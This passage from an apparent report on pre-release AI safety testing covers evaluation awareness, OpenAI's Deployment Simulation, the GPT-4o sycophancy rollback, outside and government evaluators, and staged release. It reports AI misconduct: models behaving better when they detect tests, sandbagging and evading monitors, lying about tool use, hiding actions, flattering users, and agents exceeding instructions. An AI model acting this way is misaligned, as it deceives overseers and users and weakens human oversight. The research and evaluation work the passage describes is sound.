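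The second gap arises because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Results on such prompts are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use, and they can mislead about whether a new model is safer than the old one. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares these results with what happened in ChatGPT after release. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

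The third gap is evaluation awareness. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, the test will overstate how well the model behaves in real use, and more tests of the same kind will repeat the error.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked several questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get something useful done or to assess the model. The transcript's score is the share of questions that the model answers with "evaluation":

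P(eval) = ("evaluation" answers) / (questions asked)

They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always scores test transcripts higher than real ones gets 1.

The twelve models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, well above chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

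The exact scores depend on which question the researchers ask. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" no more than 5 percent of the time when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but more than 89 percent when asked where the transcript came from. Li and colleagues therefore picked the best combination of up to five questions for each model. They also found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models being measured.

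Asking directly also gives only an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can spot a test when prompted may never consider the possibility on its own. Researchers can look for unprompted awareness by reading the reasoning that many models write before answering. The rates vary widely with the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as an evaluation less than 5 percent of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, reports an "extremely low" rate. But according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15 percent of behavioral audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Anthropic reported a significantly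 higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, than for prior models.

A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Researchers can look for this by training a probe on the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau did this with six openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and the written signs stayed below 0.19. Models may often notice tests without mentioning it, or the probe may partly detect something else, such as how much a prompt resembles an exam question.

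In April 2026, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, this activity showed signs that the model was aware of being tested, including cases where it had written nothing about it, according to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

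A model can recognize that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. Researchers therefore have to measure two things separately: whether the model recognizes the test, and whether that recognition changes its behavior.

Some of the strongest evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior comes from experiments that suppress the internal signs of that awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features of the model's internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as Hobbhahn would expect if awareness had been improving its behavior. Suppression can have side effects, though. Heidari and colleagues found that changing internal activity too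 strongly made some models produce empty or degenerate answers.

The effect was narrower in Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with human misuse and harmful instructions from a developer, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with this awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

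Other studies have found little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' written statements that they are being tested have little influence on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study that tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model obeys harmful requests depending on whether it believes it is being observed. Only five models had a gap above 1 percent.

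Knecht and colleagues' finding is reassuring only about awareness that models put in writing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to add a harmless kind of label to its code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then rewrote its reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. Because they had trained these models to behave differently in tests, the result shows that such a gap can persist without any written sign of awareness, but not how often it occurs in commercial models.

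A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply with a harmful request more readily if the request appears to have no real consequences.

Researchers disagree about what to do when a model seems to know it is in a test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Li and colleagues take the milder view that results from a recognizable test are conditional, and want developers to publish awareness scores next to them so readers can allow for a difference in behavior.

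The milder view seems right for most red teaming. Working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if the model knew it was in a test when an attacker got them out of it. Awareness matters much more when testers want to know what a model would choose to do without supervision and find nothing wrong. Even then, they can learn something by suppressing the signs of awareness and checking whether the behavior changes, as Anthropic did. The evaluator's refusal is also understandable, because outsiders usually can't look inside the model to run that check.

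### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Developers can narrow all three gaps by testing a new model on conversations that real people have already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 16, 2026) introduced a method for this called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the steps in detail.

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave and already has conversations with GPT-5.2. It removes identifying information from them, picks user messages at random, and keeps each conversation up to that message. It deletes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, then has GPT-5.4 write a new reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen before. Another model then labels the replies with fixed instructions, and OpenAI counts how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. If *r*(5.4 →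 5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, the forecast is simply

*r*(5.4) ≈ *r*(5.4 → 5.2)

After release, OpenAI applies the same labels to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the predicted rate with the observed one. This comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish safety forecasts that can be proved wrong.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of forbidden content, such as hate speech, and misaligned actions, such as lying about using a tool. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes, and reconstructed the others for earlier releases.

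The simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes, meaning those in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI also had results from its difficult prompts for 13 of these changes. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts in seven (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the test could not detect any change. When small changes were included, the gap was narrower, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

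The simulated rates were also often close to the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across all the forecasts, the correlation with real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecaster who knew only which categories were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others.

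The audit would also have caught the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in these releases. GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A red team would probably not have thought of this in advance. However, Williams and colleagues ran the audit retrospectively, and catching one fairly common behavior is limited evidence that the method would find others.

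Replaying real conversations also made it much harder for the model to recognize the test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare real use, simulated use and six groups of ordinary tests. They asked the model to classify each transcript, and they searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

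| GPT-5.2 in | Classified as a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
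| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The model mostly identified ordinary tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The comparison used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model might notice that an older one wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the original writer still influenced how test-like a conversation looked even after the last nine messages were regenerated. This problem would probably be worse for an auditor who used one company's conversations to test another company's model.

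### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did no better overall than the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates already measured for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule penalizes a forecast rate *p* more heavily the more surprising it makes the real result of *K* failures in *N* replies:

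penalty = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Some of the individual forecasts show why the gains and losses canceled out. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
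| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that the rate of lying about tools would triple. But it wrongly predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by more than half, and under the scoring rule this error slightly outweighed the accurate forecast.

The calculator-hacking forecast was the worst. The simulation predicted a steep fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The method badly underestimated the same behavior that its audit had supposedly been able to catch in an earlier model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the forecasts.

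They defend the method by pointing out that it beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most for a launch decision. But the developer learns which changes were large only after release, so it can't use the simulation for those categories and the old rates for the rest.

Despite the method's name, the forecasts were also not all registered before release. OpenAI registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The simulation did better than difficult prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the results and caution against treating it as confirmation.

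To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. In the worst categories, the results were far from the model's real behavior, which they should have matched. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulated product and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that the simulation used a different system to generate replies, a problem it has since fixed. Until it publishes another set of forecasts, nobody outside the company can tell how much the fix helped.

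A copy of the product is especially hard to build for agents, which may use hundreds of tools in one task. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses. For a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, it gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI then tested whether another model could tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. That model picked the wrong session 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had them. Guessing would give 50 percent. The result is promising, but few outside companies have such complete records of their users' work, and one model's failure to detect the simulation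 doesn't prove that the forecasts will be accurate.

The simulation also covers only the next reply. In early experiments, generating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But when the method places a new model at the end of a long chat, the older model has written the earlier replies. If the new model tends to drift into strange behavior after answering 15 questions itself, as Bing did, the simulation may never show it.

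OpenAI left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, developers who use the model through its API, and people who do not let it use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could differ from the rest in ways that matter for safety.

Outsiders don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Tests with WildChat still identified which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time, so an independent auditor could use them as a rough check on a company's claims.

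### What ordinary traffic leaves out

OpenAI presents Deployment Simulation as an addition to red teaming. In its experiments, the method could not be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Ordinary users rarely try to build weapons or take over other people's agents, so a random sample of real use contains few of the worst attacks and perhaps none by a skilled attacker. A red team can produce hundreds of such attacks in an afternoon.

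Old conversations also can't include uses that only the new model makes possible. If a model becomes good enough to break into computer networks, criminals who found its predecessor useless will start to use it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimates. That would help with known dangers that are rare in ordinary traffic, but they concede that it would not be enough if nothing in the old conversations calls for the model's new abilities. Developers still need people to imagine situations that would call for those abilities and test the model in them.

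## From test results to the decision to launch

A test result leads to a correction only if someone with the authority to delay, change or cancel a launch acts on it. Frontier developers usually hold that authority themselves, and they also earn money from the launch. OpenAI, for example, received a warning about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and launched it anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes separately, combined them and then evaluated the combined model.

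OpenAI's evaluation of the update began with fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and did not list it among the checks for this update. In the last step, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

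OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

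The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on these impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

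OpenAI made two separate mistakes. It failed to look for sycophancy, and it failed to heed the people who had noticed something wrong.

The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to watch for it. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding it, because its metrics included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had been trained to increase. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the A/B test, so the favorable test result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

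The decision to overrule the testers is easier to defend. Only some of them had doubts, their concerns were partly about tone and style, and a company that delayed a launch for every vague doubt would seldom release anything. But OpenAI could have spent a few more days finding out what felt wrong to them. Red teamers are often in a similar position, when their evidence is a few worrying conversations and most test scores are good.

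The two mistakes also need different remedies. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, which will help with sycophancy but not with other behaviors that nobody has thought to measure. So that it would heed warnings, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI would still decide whether a warning was serious enough. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give feedback before some launches, and it said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

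### A launch that OpenAI stopped

By September 2026, OpenAI had given behavioral tests a larger role in its release decisions. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model before employees could use it, well before any public launch.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that internal tests had found more deception than in the previous model, including cases where Astra did not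 accurately disclose its actions.

This time OpenAI had tests for the kind of failure that occurred, and it acted on the results. The model was better than its predecessor in some respects, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it, as it had with GPT-4o. The decision is evidence that alignment tests can now stop a launch at OpenAI.

The test results alone may not have been enough to delay the launch without the other pressures on OpenAI at the time. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it announced the delay, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after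 the announcement. Jain's quoted remarks include no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month despite unfavorable test results. When its researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI reasoned that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave. In other tests, the model appeared less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behavior about half as often as they did with Sol. The company also added monitoring for misalignment whenever outside users had the model use tools.

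That may have been a sensible judgment, but the favorable results are less certain if the model can hide poor performance from its testers. And because OpenAI published this explanation on the day of the launch, no one outside the company could challenge the decision beforehand.

### How much time outside testers get

Outside testers could provide a check on launch decisions if they had enough time with the model. These testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published figures on testing time, then spot-checked and corrected them.

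| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
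| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

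Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Most of these periods are much shorter. GPT-5 came closest among the recent models, with METR getting access four weeks before release.

METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with GPT-5 a year later, so the figures don't show a steady decline. They also leave out the many models with no published testing period, and a tester may have received a version that differed from the released one. But a short period can keep a tester from giving a formal assessment, as it did with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. It decided against a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Anthropic released the model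 on February 5.

In July 2026, several testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that conditions were getting worse. Some said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reach its cap on requests before they can run a large evaluation. Good tests have also become more expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said that building a harder cybersecurity benchmark responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

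Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator needs access to unreleased models to do its work, attract funding and keep its expertise current. If it insists on more time or publishes a harsh report, the company can choose a different evaluator for the next model. The evaluator therefore has a reason to accept poor terms and word its criticism carefully, even without a threat from the company. The Axios story contains no example of a company punishing a critical tester, but companies would have little reason to punish testers who had already adjusted their behavior.

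### Evaluators inside the companies

More testing time just before release would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses harm a model could cause while the company is still training it or using it internally. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with its successor's training. Testers also can't learn from the final version whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or how staff respond when the monitors find something. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators work within the company with the same access as employees.

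Anthropic announced such an arrangement on October 15, 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* reports that six METR staff received employee-like access, and compares this to the access of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

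OpenAI followed a month later, on November 16, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies AI systems' behavior) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

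The assignments are narrow compared with an employee's access. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Such a review might have caught in 2025 that the set of tests lacked a sycophancy evaluation.

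Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more. Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them without being forced to. But he thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's September 12 pledge, and hoped the pilot would be a step toward fulfilling it.

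OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which may matter as much as the amount of access Apollo gets. If Apollo finds nothing wrong, readers can learn whether it had enough time to look properly and which systems it could not examine. A redaction or delay can still hide a finding during the weeks when it would matter most to a launch. As the companies describe them, the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access and a right to publish, but no power to stop a release.

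### The US government's early access

The US government has more power to stop a launch. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The testing is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for earlier access. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a framework in which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

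The new framework is also formally voluntary. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the legal journal Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it.

That month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). After seeing this, a developer may not feel free to refuse a request for early access.

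The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's October article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, came to a similar conclusion. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

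The government's involvement addresses one weakness of private testing, because officials don't depend on a company's goodwill for their next contract. But nobody outside the process knows what result would lead them to delay a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticized the action against Fable 5 for following no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. Without a published standard, developers can't know which failures they must fix before launch, and the public can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons. The James Madison Institute fears that any such power over releases will eventually become a political tool.

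### Why a developer tests too little

Even a careful and honest company may test less than society would want, because most of the harm from a bad product falls on other people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies this problem with an economic model of one developer and *N* other people.

The developer has a new AI product with a known benefit and an uncertain harm. If everyone uses it, the total benefit is *uN*², and the expected harm to each person is *σ*²*N*². Since *N*² appears in both terms, it cancels when they are compared, leaving a total benefit of *u* and an expected harm of *σ*² to each person. The more the product differs from existing ones, the larger *σ*² is. The developer sets a price that captures the whole benefit, but it is only one of the *N* + 1 people who suffer the harm.

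Time is divided into two periods. In the first, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test on a tiny group. Either way it learns exactly how harmful the product is, and in the second period it decides whether to sell to everyone or withdraw. Since a full release is as informative as a test, the only advantage of testing first is that it avoids harm during the first period. The cost is the benefit that people miss while they wait. The developer therefore runs a test only if its own expected harm exceeds the benefit:

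*σ*² > *u*

An ideal planner, who counts everyone's benefits and harms, would run a test whenever

*σ*² > *u* / (*N* + 1)

Suppose there are 99 people besides the developer and the benefit *u* is 10. The product has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm to each person, so the expected harm per person is 1. The developer expects to gain 10 and lose 1, and releases the product to everyone without a test. The planner weighs the benefit of 10 against a total expected harm of 100 across all 100 people, and insists on a test.

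If the product turns out to be harmful, the developer will withdraw it in the second period, because its own loss of 20 is more than the 10 it earns. By then everyone has been exposed to the harm for a full period. If the harm were 5 per person, the developer would keep selling, even though the total harm of 500 would be 50 times what it earns.

Guerreiro and colleagues use the model to compare several kinds of regulation. Requiring official approval before full release is not enough, because the developer still has an incentive to build products that are too novel and too risky. Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes others works perfectly in the model, since it then faces the same costs and benefits as the planner. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the payment is capped at its revenue, the developer in the example expects to pay only 0.5 (a 5 percent chance of losing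 10). It expects to come out 8.5 ahead, so it still skips the test.

Combining a mandatory test with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when the developer's payments are capped. The mandatory test prevents the developer from releasing an untested product, and the prospect of liability makes the developer withdraw a product that the test shows to be too harmful. The combination is wasteful only when a product is so safe that everyone would be better off with an immediate release, and the waste is small if the test is short compared with the product's useful life.

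The mandatory test has to measure harm, whereas companies usually run beta tests to learn whether customers like a product. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update mostly tested whether users liked it. Sycophancy also fits a separate case in the paper, in which a product leads users to act against their own interests. The developer suffers none of this harm, so in the paper's model it has even less reason to hold the product back. But OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which suggests that concern for its users or its reputation can provide some restraint that the model leaves out.

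The result also depends on the assumption that one test, even on a tiny group, reveals all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and mention that in a more complex version, larger tests could reveal more. The assumption is far too optimistic for rare failures, or for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

Suppose the test in the example detects a harmful product only half the time. After a clean result, the chance that the product is harmful falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. The total expected harm to the 100 people is then about 51, still five times the benefit. But a developer with capped liability expects to lose only about 0.8, counting both the harm it suffers and what it pays others, so it would launch. A regulator that required the test and accepted the clean result would have allowed a product expected to do more harm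 than good.

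## Limited release, monitoring and rollback

No test before launch finds every failure, but a staged release limits how many people a missed failure reaches. The developer can learn more at each stage, but more people are at risk and less can be undone.

| Step | Who bears the risk | What the developer can observe | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, and anyone whose systems the model can reach | Whole sessions, often including the model's written reasoning | Nearly everything, except for information that has left the company |
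| Selected outside users | Vetted organizations and their customers | Expert reports, and uses the developer had not thought of | Each user's access, but not what they have already made with the model |
| Pilot or beta test | Volunteers, and the people they deal with | Ordinary use, and failures common enough to occur in a small group | The whole trial, at little cost to anyone |
| General release on the developer's servers | The public | Rare failures and real misuse, if the monitoring detects them | Access for everyone, but not the harm already done |
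| Published weights | The public | Only what people choose to report | Nothing, once others have copies |

A small pilot group will miss rare failures. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a day for a month, and none of the 300,000 tasks goes wrong. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The results also leave out failures that nobody notices.

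### How staged release began

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. In May it adopted "staged release", which left time after each stage to evaluate the effects. It released four versions in all over nine months, each larger than the last, and gave partners who studied misuse early access to the larger ones.

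The partners' findings influenced the last step of the release. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the medium model's text at 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the second-largest model and 6.91 for the largest. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" but acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat.

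OpenAI published each version as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could therefore cancel the next release, but it couldn't recall versions people had already downloaded. It also couldn't directly see what people did with their copies, so the lack of evidence of misuse was not very reassuring.

With GPT-3, OpenAI restricted access instead. In June 2020 it opened a private beta of a programming interface (API) through which customers could send text to the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it could go live and cut off customers whose applications caused harm. OpenAI (2020) argued that offering the model through an API was "inherently safer" than publishing it, because the company could not adjust access to a published model if harmful uses emerged. It also acknowledged a commercial motive, since the API brought in money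 for its research.

According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company designed its rules and detection tools around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malicious code. But in the first two years after release, it caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved long articles. A pilot with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts could be the greater risk.

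This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's early forecasts were wrong. Tools designed to find political content and malicious code should have made those kinds of misuse look more common than they were. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent propaganda team would try to look like an ordinary customer.

### The case for iterative deployment

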